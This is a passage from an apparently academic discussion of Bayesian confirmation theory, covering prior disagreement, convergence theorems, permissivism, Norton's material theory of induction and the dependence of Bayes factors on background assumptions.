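The notation cannot show which reading is right, since an assumption can go into either K or P. The difference is harder to hide when people are not certain. Let t be a person's credence that the source is accurate rather than a liar, and suppose that it does not depend on whether H is true. The Bayes factor for H is then

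(0.1 + 0.8t) / (0.9 − 0.8t).

The factor is 9 when t is 1, about 2.3 when t is 0.75, 1 when t is 0.5, and about 0.43 when t is 0.25. So the report supports H for anyone who thinks the source is more likely to be accurate than lying, and counts against H for anyone who thinks the opposite. We can't move a credence of 0.75 into K, because it is not something we take for granted, but we could put the person's reasons for it there, if they have any.

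For this to be only a difference of background, Ruth and Sam would in effect need to have the same P before any evidence came in. They would need to agree on how probable the report is for each combination of a true or false H and an accurate or lying source, and on how probable it is that the source is accurate, given any information about the source or none. If they agreed on all this, and differed only because Ruth had heard the source give mostly right answers and Sam had heard mostly wrong ones, they could pool their experience and the disagreement would disappear. But subjective Bayesians deny that rational people must start with the same P. If neither of them has come across the source, and Ruth is simply more trusting, they have the same K and a different P.

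Opposed verdicts can arise even when people agree on what every specific hypothesis predicts. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, explains that E supports H when H makes E more probable than it was already, and that the earlier probability of E is an average over H and all its rivals. Suppose a coin has a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of landing heads. Ruth and Sam both have a credence of 50% that it is fair, but they divide the rest differently:

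| | Credence in 20% | Credence in 50% (fair) | Credence in 90% | Probability of heads | Credence in "fair" after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Sam | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Ruth and Sam know the same facts about a coin and start with the same credence that it is fair. Ruth thinks any bias is probably towards tails, while Sam thinks it is probably towards heads. When the coin lands heads, the result is evidence for Ruth that the coin is fair and evidence for Sam that it isn't.

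### Whether the differences wash out

De Finetti did accept one kind of objectivity. He quotes the statistician Jerome Cornfield, who saw it in the way people with very different priors reach nearly the same posteriors once they have enough data. Philosophers call this the *washing out* of priors.

Strevens illustrates how evidence can outweigh initial degrees of belief with a set of hypotheses that each give a different chance that a raven is black. Suppose two-thirds of the ravens we see are black. Every three ravens then favour a chance of 2/3 over 1/2 by a factor of about 1.19. These factors multiply, so the total is about 30 after 60 ravens and about 24 million after 300. Someone who began by favouring 1/2 by a thousand to one would favour 2/3 by then. However, Strevens notes that for any amount of evidence, there is some initial bias strong enough to resist it.

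In the raven case, everyone agrees on the likelihoods, but a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 does not require such agreement. If two people conditionalize on the same endless stream of data and agree about which propositions have probability zero, each must be certain that their two sets of probabilities for the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related result in 1982 for hypotheses stated in a formal language. If the data are rich enough to distinguish any two possibilities the language can describe, each person must be certain that their credence in every hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Neither theorem guarantees how soon this will happen.

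Ruth and Sam's disagreement about the source can shrink in this way. Suppose Ruth starts with a credence of 0.9 that the source is accurate and Sam with 0.1, and they test the source on questions whose answers they know. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the source is accurate by 9. After two right answers, Sam's credence is 0.9 and Ruth's is about 0.999, and both would now take the report as support for H. But if Sam had started at exactly 0, no number of right answers would have raised his credence. This is why the theorems require agreement about what has a probability of zero.

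Now suppose that Ruth and Sam can't test the source and can only ask it repeatedly whether H is true. The source makes independent errors and answers "yes" nine times in ten. We would expect these answers both from an accurate source if H is true and from a liar if H is false, so they never help to decide between the two. Ruth and Sam both began with a credence of 50% in H, yet as the answers accumulate, Ruth's credence approaches 90% and Sam's approaches 10%. Their predictions still merge, because both come to expect nine "yes" answers in ten. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem therefore holds in this case, but it concerns future data, which here never settle whether H is true.

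Strevens gives a more familiar example of the same problem. One person thinks that a benevolent, all-knowing god would give us a life of ease, and another thinks that such a god would test our faith with hunger and disease. Every new catastrophe counts against the god's existence for the first person and in favour of it for the second. For people to converge on the truth in such cases, the hypotheses must have what John Earman calls *observational distinguishability*, which means that for any two rivals, one entails some possible observation that the other rules out. Everyone has to give such an observation the same likelihoods, 1 and 0, so it can eliminate a hypothesis whatever else people disagree about. Scientific theories often don't meet this condition, because a theory usually predicts an observation only with the help of further assumptions.

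Agreement about what has a probability of zero is also more demanding than it sounds. Eagle points out that there are too many possible infinite sequences of heads and tails for anyone to give each of them a probability above zero. Everyone has to give most of them a probability of zero in advance, and people can differ over which. Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 10% to the law that a certain coin always lands heads, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all the possible chances of heads. Sam spreads all of his probability evenly over the possible chances, which gives the same predictions as Carnap's formula with λ = 2. After 99 heads in a row, Ruth is 92% confident of the law. Sam's credence in the law is still 0 and always will be, even though he is 99% confident that the next toss will land heads.

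Earman also complains that the theorems have a "narcissistic character", because they show only that each person will be confident of reaching the truth. Strevens does not find this very worrying, since the confidence rests on an assumption about what evidence exists. The lack of a timetable seems more serious. Eagle argues that without one, the theorems can't explain why scientists agree as much as they do now. The raven case is better in this respect, because when people agree on the likelihoods, Strevens can show that their opinions will probably move closer to the truth over any given period, not just eventually.

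De Finetti could not have used these theorems as they stand, because their proofs assume *countable additivity*, which he called "unjustified and even untenable". Countable additivity extends the addition rule for probabilities to infinite lists of alternatives. It rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each ticket has probability zero but some ticket is sure to win.

In 2013 Gordon Belot argued that the certainty the theorems describe is a defect in Bayesianism. Call a person open-minded about a hypothesis if, however much data they have seen, more data could still push their credence in it above or below 1/2. For any such person, we can construct a sequence of data that pushes their credence above 1/2, then below it, and so on forever. Belot proved that such sequences are typical in a topological sense, yet the person must assign probability zero to encountering one.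 He considered this a kind of arrogance that the theory forces on us.

Belot's result is less damaging if we doubt that this sense of "typical" tells us what to expect. By the same standard, a typical sequence of coin tosses has no long-run frequency of heads, and hardly anyone expects that of a fair coin. Adam Elga replied in 2016 that people who reject countable additivity, as de Finetti did, can avoid the arrogance. But they lose the theorems' guarantee that differences will wash out.

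Even if people's credences converged completely, some disagreement about support would remain. Huber argues that if evidence is to keep its force as we become more certain of it, we have to measure support from a person's first credences, before they had any evidence. We can then get almost any degree of support by choosing those credences suitably, and later convergence does not help because the first credences never drop out of the calculation. Suppose that Ruth starts with a credence of 1% in a theory and Sam with 60%, and that they agree on evidence with a Bayes factor of 9,801. Both end up at 99% or more, but on the difference measure the evidence supports the theory by 98 percentage points for Ruth and only 40 for Sam. They agree on the Bayes factor, but they might not if the hypothesis were composite.

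### Uniqueness and permissivism

If data do not always remove disagreement, we can ask whether rational people could have started with different credences. The uniqueness thesis implies that rational people with the same evidence must have the same credences. *Permissivism* is the denial of uniqueness. Subjective Bayesians are extreme permissivists, but a permissivist can reject most coherent priors as unreasonable and still accept more than one. Eagle defends a view of this kind.

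The most natural argument for permissivism is that reasonable people disagree. Eagle's example is the geologist J Harlen Bretz, who argued that a gigantic flood had carved out the Channeled Scablands of Washington State. Bretz was struck by how improbable the landscape was without a flood. Most other geologists thought such a flood so improbable to begin with that the landscape did not convince them, at least until there was evidence of an enormous glacial lake that could have caused the flood. Suppose, for illustration, that the landscape had a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of a flood. Someone with a prior of 5% would then be 98% sure of the flood, while someone with a prior of 1 in 100,000 would give it only about 1%.

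This is a good case for permissivism about credences, but both sides can agree that the landscape supported the flood, and even by how much. To show that rational people can disagree about the *direction* of support, a permissivist has to allow different conditional probabilities, or different ways of dividing credence among the rivals, as in the coin example. Eagle thinks we should allow this too. No rule determines how many cases we need before we expect a pattern to continue, or when our early data are unlikely to be representative.

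Roger White argued in 2005 that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If my evidence makes it equally rational to believe that a defendant is guilty or to believe that he is innocent, it is hard to see why I should weigh the evidence instead of taking a pill that gives me one of the two beliefs at random. Eagle discusses a version of the argument about where people learn their standards. If I had gone to a different graduate school, I might now think that E counts against H, and I may have chosen my school because of the city it was in. Once I know this, it seems odd to go on trusting my judgment about E.

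Miriam Schoenfield replies that we each have *epistemic standards*, or ways of judging evidence, and that having them involves thinking that they tend to lead to the truth. From my point of view, the pill could easily give me a false belief, so I have a good reason not to take it. We can check this with Ruth and Sam by measuring inaccuracy as the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. After the report, Ruth's credence in H is 0.9, so she expects an inaccuracy of 0.09 from her own credence and 0.73 from Sam's. A pill that gave her one of these credences at random would have an expected inaccuracy of 0.41, so she would be foolish to take it.

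This answers White's question about the pill. But Sam can make the same calculation and get the same numbers in favour of his own credence, and so could a conspiracy theorist with coherent credences. Schoenfield's reply therefore shows that a permissivist's views can be stable, but it doesn't show that their standards are better than the alternatives. Eagle accepts that there is no neutral standpoint from which to compare standards, and that someone with reliable ones may have been lucky in their training. He admits it is unsettling to think that scientific rationality could involve luck or convention.

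Christopher Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2014) also argues that White's objections fail, and Eagle draws on it for a difficulty with uniqueness. We want our initial credences to be neutral between hypotheses, but we also want everyone to learn sensibly from evidence, and these aims conflict. Take the hypothesis, which goes back to David Hume, that bread has nourished us until now but will not from tomorrow. It fits all our evidence as well as the hypothesis that bread will go on nourishing us. If the one rational prior gives the two equal probability, a lifetime of eating bread gives us no reason to prefer either. If it favours the ordinary hypothesis, it isn't neutral, and our evidence so far could not have led us to believe the strange one even if it were true.

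Defenders of uniqueness have tried to describe the right prior with the *principle of maximum entropy*. It tells us to choose the probability function that spreads probability most evenly, as measured by entropy, among those that fit what we know. If we know only that a die has six faces, the principle gives each face a probability of 1/6. Eagle objects that the result often depends on how we describe the possibilities. He also thinks the principle is too precise about how fast we should learn, since some reasonable people draw conclusions more boldly than others.

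Permissivists have to explain why scientists agree as much as they do. Eagle, following Hume, argues that we share instincts, which natural selection may have given us, and that scientists learn from their teachers what counts as a serious hypothesis or a good test. An impermissivist can accept this account of how the agreement arose and still ask whether those teachers were right.

The two views also differ about Ruth and Sam when neither knows anything about the source. A permissivist can say that both are rational, and that the report is evidence for H relative to Ruth's credences and against H relative to Sam's. An impermissivist has to say that at most one of them is rational. If we apply the principle of indifference to whether the source is accurate or lying, t is 1/2 and the Bayes factor is 1, so the report is not evidence either way and both Ruth and Sam are wrong. It would also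 follow that a stranger's report can't support anything until we have learned something about strangers.

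## The view that only local facts make something evidence

Ruth and Sam disagreed about what a stranger's report supports. A permissivist would say the answer depends on each person's credences, and an impermissivist would say it depends on the one correct prior. John Norton, a historian and philosopher of physics, would say it depends on facts about the stranger. On his view, any probability Ruth and Sam give before they have such facts is only an opinion.

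Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. Chemists readily rely on inferences like the first, but the second is weak. This difference comes from facts about the materials. Samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

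Norton concludes that facts like these, not an inference's form, are its *warrant*, meaning what makes it a good inference. He calls this the *material theory of induction*, where "induction" covers any inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises. He contrasts it with formal theories, which supply a universal template, and counts Bayesianism among them, with the probability calculus as its template. Since each warranting fact holds only in some domain, his slogan is "all induction is local".

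The facts warrant an inference whether or not anyone knows about them. Norton therefore agrees with universalists that support is a relation between propositions, not a matter of opinion. But he denies that any one logic describes this relation everywhere.

### Marie Curie's tenth of a gram

Marie Curie isolated about a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. From this one sample, she stated that radium chloride crystals in general are elongated needles, exactly like those of barium chloride. Norton (2022) points out in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* that she generalized selectively. The sample was also in Paris, at about room temperature, and weighed a tenth of a gram, but she did not conclude that all radium chloride is like that. The rule "some As are B, so all As are B" does not distinguish between these properties.

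Norton finds the warrant for Curie's inference in nineteenth-century crystallography. *Haüy's Principle* states that each crystalline substance generally has a single characteristic crystal form. Mathematicians and chemists took a long time to work out the technical meaning of "form", which places every crystal in one of seven families defined by the axes of its lattice. Table salt belongs to the cubic family, though its crystals are not all little cubes. Curie also had support from the law of isomorphism, which states that chemically analogous substances form similar crystals. No such principle supports generalizing from a sample's weight or the city it is in.

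The inference could still be wrong, because Haüy's Principle holds only "generally" and some substances form more than one type of crystal. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), uses this to explain why the inference is not just a deduction with a hidden premise. The principle and the sample together entail only that all radium chloride has this crystal form unless radium chloride is an exception, so concluding that all of it does have this form takes an inductive step.

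Another of Norton's examples shows how much can depend on a single fact. Galileo found that the distances a body falls in successive equal times are in the ratios 1, 3, 5, 7. The sequence would continue with 9 and 11 if these are the odd numbers, with 11 and 13 if they are 1 followed by the odd primes, or with 2 and 7 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2,645.

But Galileo also held that the ratios stay the same whatever unit of time we use. If we double the unit, we have to add the distances in pairs. The odd numbers then give 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratios 1, 3 and 5. The primes give 4, 12 and 24, so they fail the test. Using mathematics that Galileo did not have, one can prove that a law passes this test for every unit only if the distance fallen in the t-th interval is proportional to

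tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ, for some p above 0.

The first two distances are enough to determine p. Their ratio is 2ᵖ − 1, which equals 3 only if p is 2. The formula then becomes 2t − 1, which gives the odd numbers.

### The argument that no rule holds everywhere

Norton's general argument starts from the definition of induction, in which a conclusion rules out some possibilities that the premises leave open. So for any pattern of inductive inference, we can describe a world in which using it would be a mistake. Generalizing from chemical samples, for example, would be futile in a world without stable chemical properties. We should therefore use the pattern only if our world is not like that, which is a contingent fact. Norton argues that this fact is enough to warrant the inference. Any rule added to explain why the inference is good must also go beyond the premises, so it too fails in some worlds, and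 using it also depends on a contingent fact.

He then argues that no single fact could warrant every induction. John Stuart Mill proposed the uniformity of nature as such a fact, but nature is not uniform in most respects, and if we say only that it is uniform in *some* respects, we still don't know which ones. We could join all the local facts into one enormous fact, but to use it we would have to find the part that applies to the case at hand.

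Norton distinguishes a bad inference from an unlucky one. Many snowy winters in a stable climate warrant the prediction that the next one will be snowy, even if it turns out not to be. The same record may not warrant that prediction if the climate is warming, even if the next winter is snowy.

A universalist can accept all these examples and reject the conclusion. Suppose the climate is warming but nobody has noticed any sign of it. The universalist will say that the snowy winters still support snow next year, given what people know, but that this evidence is misleading, as Hertz's evidence about cathode rays was. The possibility of hostile worlds shows that the reliability of an induction depends on contingent facts, which hardly anyone disputes, but it shows the same about support only if support requires reliability.

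Norton's theory requires a warranting fact to be true. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he answers two objections to this requirement. Weintraub pointed out that if chemists justifiably believed that bismuth was not an element, they would hardly be justified in generalizing its melting point, whatever the facts were. Norton replies that the fault would lie in their beliefs, not in the logic. Jackson objected that eighteenth-century astronomers made good predictions from Newton's laws, which are not exactly true. Norton replies that our best theory of gravity gives Newton's results wherever gravity is weak, as it was in the cases they studied.

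His case against universal rules rests largely on the failure of the ones philosophers have proposed. The probability calculus is the strongest remaining candidate, so he needs a separate argument against it.

### A system with possibilities but no probabilities

Norton (2010), in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction*, gives this argument, using an imaginary system known as the dome. A point mass rests at the top of a dome and can slide without friction. Norton designed the dome so that, in suitable units, the outward acceleration of the mass equals the square root of its distance r from the top. At the top r is zero, so there is no acceleration and the mass can stay there for ever. But for any time T, Newton's laws also allow this:

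r = 0 until time T, and r = (t − T)⁴/144 afterwards.

Differentiating twice gives an acceleration of (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, as required. So the mass can also rest until time T and then slide off in any direction, without any push or tremor to start it. Newton's laws allow every value of T and do not make any of them more probable than another. (Norton describes a similar case with an endless row of masses joined by springs, which can start moving because each mass gets its push from the next.)

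Suppose we know all this and know that the mass is at rest at time 0. How strongly does that support the hypothesis that it will start moving within a given interval?

We can answer the corresponding question about a radioactive atom. According to physics, the atom has a probability of 1 − exp(−T/τ) of decaying within time T, where the constant τ (tau) depends on the element. Norton thinks any other degree of belief would be perverse. The formula also implies that an atom that has lasted a long time is no more likely to decay in the next second than a new one.

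The dome has no memory either, so if any probability formula fits it, it should be this one. But the formula needs a value for τ, and the dome's physics doesn't provide one. If τ is 0.1, the probability that the mass moves within one unit of time is over 99.99%. If τ is 1, it is 63%, and if τ is 10, it is about 10%. Choosing a value means pretending to know something about the dome that is not in its complete physical description.

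Giving every unit of time the same small probability would avoid the need for τ, but the probabilities would add up to infinity instead of 1, because there are infinitely many units of time. Equal probabilities would also make the mass exactly twice as likely to start between times 2 and 4 as between times 1 and 2, even though the physics implies only that both are possible.

Norton concludes that the dome requires a weaker logic with three values, in which a hypothesis is necessary, impossible or merely possible given what we know. "The mass moves before time 10" and "the mass moves before time 100" are both merely possible, though the first entails the second. This logic does not obey the addition rule, since two incompatible possibilities can each have the same value as the claim that one or the other is true.

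A subjective Bayesian could choose a value for τ as a personal opinion and then conditionalize on what happens. Norton replies that evidence is supposed to overwhelm opinion eventually, and that here it never will. Until the mass moves, the evidence warrants only "possible", and any number remains an opinion. A Bayesian could also treat "possible" as short for "has some probability between 0 and 1". Norton answers that the Bayesian would then only be using probabilities to imitate a different logic. One could likewise imitate probabilities with quantities that multiply instead of adding, but this would not make multiplication the universal logic of induction.

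Norton is persuasive that no exact probability is correct for the dome, but the case against Bayesian judgments about the *direction* of support is weaker. Suppose the mass is still at rest at time 10. The hypothesis that it does not move before time 100 entails that it does not move before time 10, so by the test described earlier, this observation supports the hypothesis on every probability function that leaves both open. In Norton's logic, nothing has changed, because the hypothesis was possible before and is possible now. He says that any such shift between 0 and 1 is a shift of opinion. Yet all these functions agree on the direction, because the observation has eliminated some of the ways in which the mass could have moved before time 100.

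Norton thinks records of many domes would be as useless as records of a well-made roulette wheel, because we already know the complete physics. But if we watched a thousand domes and every mass moved within a second, we would find it hard not to expect the same of the next dome. Peden (2021) reports in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* that Richard Dawid has adapted the dome to challenge Norton with inductions that seem reasonable but appear to have no local fact warranting them.

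Norton has another argument against the addition rule. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 outcomes will occur and we have no evidence about any of them. If we give each a probability of 0.1%, we are 99.9% sure that the first will not occur, though we have no evidence against it. Peter van Inwagen argued in this way that it is extremely improbable that nothing exists, since only one possible world is empty and very many are not. Norton calls this a fallacy. Van Inwagen's argument is a doubtful way to explain why the world exists, but Norton's objection applies mainly to support in the sense of firmness. In the relevance sense, a high prior is not support, because no evidence has raised it.

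### Whether the facts can go into the background

Bayesians can accept Norton's account of Curie and put Haüy's Principle into the background K. Suppose K includes the information that 95% of substances have a single crystal form, and that this holds whatever form the first sample has. Then finding one sample of a substance with a certain form makes it at least 95% probable that all samples of it have that form. Finding the sample in Paris doesn't make it similarly probable that all samples are in Paris, because nothing in K connects one sample's location with the others'. Bayesians can therefore apply the same calculus in every domain, using different background facts. This reply gives Bayesianism the role Howson describes when he says it supplies "the logic of consistent reasoning" (quoted in de Canson 2025, *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*).

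Norton thinks that adding probabilities to such cases is often superfluous. Once we know that Galileo's ratios do not depend on the unit of time, we can find the law without probabilities. He is right about cases where a fact eliminates every rival but one, but his view is less convincing when the facts leave several open, as in the medical example. There we need probabilities to combine the test's error rates with how common the disease is.

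Norton's deeper answer is that the probability calculus itself needs justification. Bayes' theorem does not establish that evidential support behaves like a probability. *The Material Theory of Induction* treats this as a further assumption, which may hold in one domain and not in another. Random sampling or the laws of radioactive decay, for instance, can make it true. Norton also argues that all the standard attempts to show that it must always be true are circular.

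Someone might understandably suspect this of the argument from sure loss. In the earlier example, the argument assumes that someone who would pay $75 for one bet and $30 for the other must also be willing to pay $105 for both. The assumption that these values should add up is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

The argument from accuracy depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Suppose exactly one of three possibilities is true, and compare a credence of 1/3 in each with a credence of 0 in each, which breaks the probability axioms. If we add up the squares of the distances from the truth, the thirds score 0.67 and the zeros score 1, so the thirds are more accurate. If we add up the distances themselves, the thirds score 1.33 and the zeros still score 1, so the zeros are more accurate whichever possibility is true. To avoid circularity, we need a reason for using squares that does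 not assume that credences should be probabilities.

Even if these defences fail, the warrant for the calculus need not be a local fact. Whether the prices of bets should add up does not seem to depend on facts about crystals or the climate. *The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton's 2003 paper, makes the broader objection that the main disputes between theories of induction are about the proper standards and aims of induction, not about material facts.

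The disagreement about Curie and Galileo is therefore mostly about whether to call the local facts background assumptions or the warrant for the inference. Norton and the Bayesian agree on which facts matter and on what the evidence supports given those facts. The dome is different because both sides have the same K, the complete physics, and disagree about the form of the logic. So we can accept that evidence always depends on facts about the domain without accepting that each domain has its own logic.

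Elliott Sober takes roughly this position. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference* (1994), uses Bayesian tools to argue that past observations cannot support a prediction without substantive assumptions about the world, though he confesses to "anti-Bayesian sympathies". In one of his examples, someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls from a source that is half red and half green. We draw 250 balls, and all of them are green. As with the three marbles when every arrangement was equally probable, this supports the generalization but leaves the probability for the next ball at 1/2. (This is exactly right if we do not put the balls back. Sober does put them back, so some of the green balls could come up again.)

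Sober shows that past green emeralds support the prediction that the next will be green only if the two are positively correlated:

P(next is green and past ones were) > P(next is green) × P(past ones were green).

We might expect this correlation if we think emeralds share a microstructure and that microstructure determines colour. Sober says that if we know nothing about how emeralds get their colour, we cannot tell whether past emeralds support the prediction. He thinks simplicity cannot replace such knowledge. When scientists say they prefer a hypothesis because it is simpler, they are really relying on unstated assumptions about the world.

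Like Norton, Sober doubts that every hypothesis has an objective probability. A hypothesis about a ball in the urn has one because a known process put the ball there. But no one drew Newton's law of gravitation from an urn of possible laws, so Sober does not know what its objective prior probability could mean.

### How the facts get their own support

Haüy's Principle is itself a generalization from samples, so it needs support too. This looks like a version of David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that we cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past, because any argument from experience already assumes that it will. Norton claims that his theory avoids this problem, which he thinks arises only if we try to justify a universal rule of induction. On his theory, there is no such rule, and other facts support each particular fact.

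Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, argues that the problem returns in a stronger form. He takes Norton to hold that we can learn something by induction only if we already know a fact that warrants the inference. Just before anyone had any inductive knowledge, people knew only what they had observed and what followed from it deductively. But we learned all of Norton's warranting facts partly by induction, so nobody could have started learning by induction.

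Kelly finds the material theory attractive in several respects, but he explains why a more traditional philosopher would deny that induction rests only on local facts. Kelly trusts *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what he knows about the two papers. The traditional philosopher would say that this knowledge matters only because of more general principles about evidence, which do not depend on facts about newspapers.

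Worrall (2010), in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction*, argues that Norton's local inferences need general principles. Even if each fact rests on others, Worrall argues, we must at some stage have generalized from particular observations, and he asks what justified doing so. He prefers a sophisticated form of *hypothetico-deduction*, in which scientists propose a theory and then test the consequences they deduce from it. Norton objects that the simple form of this method is too permissive. Copernicus's astronomy predicts the positions of the planets equally well if we add his mystical claims about the sun, but those predictions do not support the mystical claims.

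Norton's reply to both critics nonetheless relies mainly on hypotheses. Scientists can assume the warranting fact they need, even if it is far more general than anything they have observed, as long as they look for support for it later. If they don't find any, they must give up the inferences that relied on it. He also thinks Kelly has confused logic with the study of belief, since a theory of what supports what does not have to explain how the first humans learned anything.

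Norton argues that in a mature science these hypotheses support one another in a dense network. For example, evidence for the conservation of energy came from falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. When Einstein showed that mass and energy are equivalent, the chemists' evidence that mass is conserved also became evidence that energy is conserved, and vice versa.

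This makes the support circular in places, but Norton thinks a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined. A fortune-teller who uses a crystal ball to show that crystal balls are reliable leaves the question undetermined, because any method could be used to endorse itself that way. In *Book Forum* (2026), Norton compares harmless circles to the two sides of an arch. Astronomical observations support an inverse-square law of gravity if we assume that planets move in ellipses, and they support the ellipses if we assume the inverse-square law. Both claims also have support from elsewhere.

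Ruth and Sam show why that outside support matters. Suppose their only evidence is a series of reports from the source that H is true. Ruth assumes that the source is accurate, infers H, and then concludes from H that the reports were correct. Sam assumes that the source is lying, infers from the same reports that H is false, and then concludes that the reports were wrong. Each uses a conclusion to support the assumption that led to it.

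Norton would say that such a standoff is unstable, because further evidence, such as tests of the source on questions with known answers, will favour one side. He holds that if *no* evidence could ever decide between two accounts, the difference between them is a matter of convention, not fact. That is hard to accept here, since H may be an ordinary claim about the world that is true or false whether or not we can find out. Kelly's objection is also strongest at the beginning of an inquiry, when there are few connections to other facts and opposite assumptions can do equally well.

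Kelly does not think this is necessarily a reason to reject the material theory. He thinks an account of induction need not answer Hume, just as a theory of perception need not refute scepticism about the external world. He adds that many Bayesians admit they have no good answer to Hume either, because their confidence that the world is regular is already in their priors.

Peden (2019), in *Direct Inference in the Material Theory of Induction*, suggests supplementing Norton's theory with *direct inference*, which moves from a proportion in a population to a conclusion about its members or samples. If 90% of the marbles in a bag are red and we know nothing else relevant about the next one, we should be 90% confident that it is red. According to Norton, Peden combines this with an argument by Donald Williams and David Stove, which relies on the fact that most large samples resemble the population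 they come from. Whatever proportion of a large population is red, for instance, over 90% of the possible samples of 1,000 match it to within 3 percentage points. We can prove this without assuming that nature is uniform. If we may treat our own sample like any other, we can infer that the population probably resembles it, which could be the first inductive step that Kelly was looking for.

Norton calls this a friendly amendment but fears it would create more problems than it solves. One difficulty is that the mathematics counts all possible samples, while we may have got ours by a method that favours unusual ones. Norton says elsewhere that we may need assurance that a sample was random, which is a fact about how someone collected it. A defender of direct inference could answer that we may trust a sample unless we have a reason to distrust it. But if that applies to every sample, whatever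 the domain, it is a universal rule of induction.

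## Whether a Bayes factor is free of background assumptions

Norton and Sober both doubt that every hypothesis has an objective prior probability, but a Bayes factor does not seem to need one. If one doctor puts the probability of disease at 1% and another at 30%, they still agree that a positive result multiplies the odds by 18. If people with different priors could always agree on the Bayes factor, it would measure what the data contribute regardless of prior beliefs.

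### Two precise hypotheses

People who start with different degrees of confidence in two hypotheses can still agree on the Bayes factor if both hypotheses are precise, meaning that each gives every possible observation a definite probability. Suppose everyone agrees that the tosses of a coin are independent and that its chance of landing heads is either 50% or 80%. The first five tosses are tails, heads, tails, heads and heads. This sequence has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, if the chance is 50%, and 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.020, if it is 80%. It therefore favours the fair coin by a factor of about 1.5 for anyone who accepts these assumptions about the tosses, however confident they were at the start that the coin was fair.

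The Bayes factor also does not depend on why the tossing stopped. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) uses the same sequence to contrast likelihoods with the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the hypothesis is true. The p-value depends on whether the experimenter planned to toss five times or to stop after two heads in a row, because the two plans allow different results. The Bayes factor uses only the probability of the sequence that occurred, which is the same under both plans.

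They also retell the story of Pratt's voltmeter. A statistician has calculated a p-value for some voltages, all below 10, and then notices that the meter cannot read above 10, so the p-value must be recalculated. The engineer says she would have used a better meter for any higher voltage, so the old calculation stands. The next day she finds out that the better meter was broken, and the statistician tells her that the analysis must change again, although no reading would have been any different. None of this affects a Bayes factor, so in this respect it needs fewer background assumptions than the p-value, its main competitor.

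### Likelihoods under a supposition

Even with precise hypotheses, we can ask why someone's credence in heads, given that the chance of heads is 80%, should be 0.8. The ratio definition of conditional probability doesn't explain this, because it derives the credence from two others that could have almost any values. Telling people to match their credences to known chances doesn't help much either, because real tosses are probably never exactly independent, so the hypotheses that statisticians use may not describe any actual chances.

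Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, rejects both explanations and develops a proposal by Frank Ramsey. To find a likelihood, we suppose that the hypothesis is true and ask how strongly we should then expect the evidence. If we suppose that the chance of heads is 80%, we should expect heads to degree 0.8, whatever we believe about the actual coin. Sprenger argues that this answers the charge that Bayesians assess evidence arbitrarily, since the hypothesis determines the likelihood.

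The Bayes factor still depends on the rest of the statistical model. For example, three heads in a row favour an 80% chance of heads over a 50% chance by a factor of 4.1 if the tosses are independent, but by a factor of only 1.6 if a faulty counter repeated the first result twice. Sprenger (2017), in *Conditional Degree of Belief*, holds that all the probabilities in Bayesian inference are relative to a model in this way. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, authors tend to write P(E | H) and leave out the background and the conditions of the test, though the likelihood depends on both.

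*Supposition and (Statistical) Models* (2023) replies that Sprenger's account conflates two kinds of supposition. In a hypothetical supposition, we add the claim that the coin is fair to what we already believe. In a subjunctive one, we ask what would happen if the coin *were* fair. If I have just seen the coin land heads and suppose hypothetically that it is fair, I am still certain that it landed heads, but if it were fair, heads would have had a 50% chance. Statistical models need subjunctive supposition, while conditional credences seem to involve the hypothetical kind. This is a gap in the explanation, but it does not cast much doubt on the numbers, because nobody proposes a likelihood other than 0.8 for heads on the hypothesis that its chance is 80%.

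### The choice of rival

When there are more than two hypotheses, people can agree on every likelihood and still disagree on the Bayes factor. Suppose an old painting comes from a workshop in Antwerp, Bruges or Ghent. Records show that a certain blue pigment appears in 30% of the Antwerp workshop's paintings, 10% of the Bruges workshop's and 60% of the Ghent workshop's. The painting contains the pigment. People who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether the pigment is evidence that the painting comes from Antwerp.

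| Antwerp compared with | Probability of the pigment on the alternative | Bayes factor for Antwerp |
|---|---|---|
| Bruges | 0.10 | 3 |
| Ghent | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Not Antwerp, with Bruges and Ghent weighted 80:20 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Not Antwerp, weighted 60:40 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Not Antwerp, weighted 20:80 | 0.50 | 0.6 |

The pigment favours Antwerp over Bruges, and Ghent over Antwerp, and everyone who accepts the records must agree on that. But to compare Antwerp with its negation, we have to average the probabilities of the pigment given Bruges and given Ghent, weighted by our credences in those cities on the supposition that the painting is not from Antwerp. The Bayes factor therefore depends on how we divide the remaining probability between Bruges and Ghent, though not on the prior probability of Antwerp. The same dependence arose when Ruth and Sam disagreed about whether a coin that had landed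 heads was fair.

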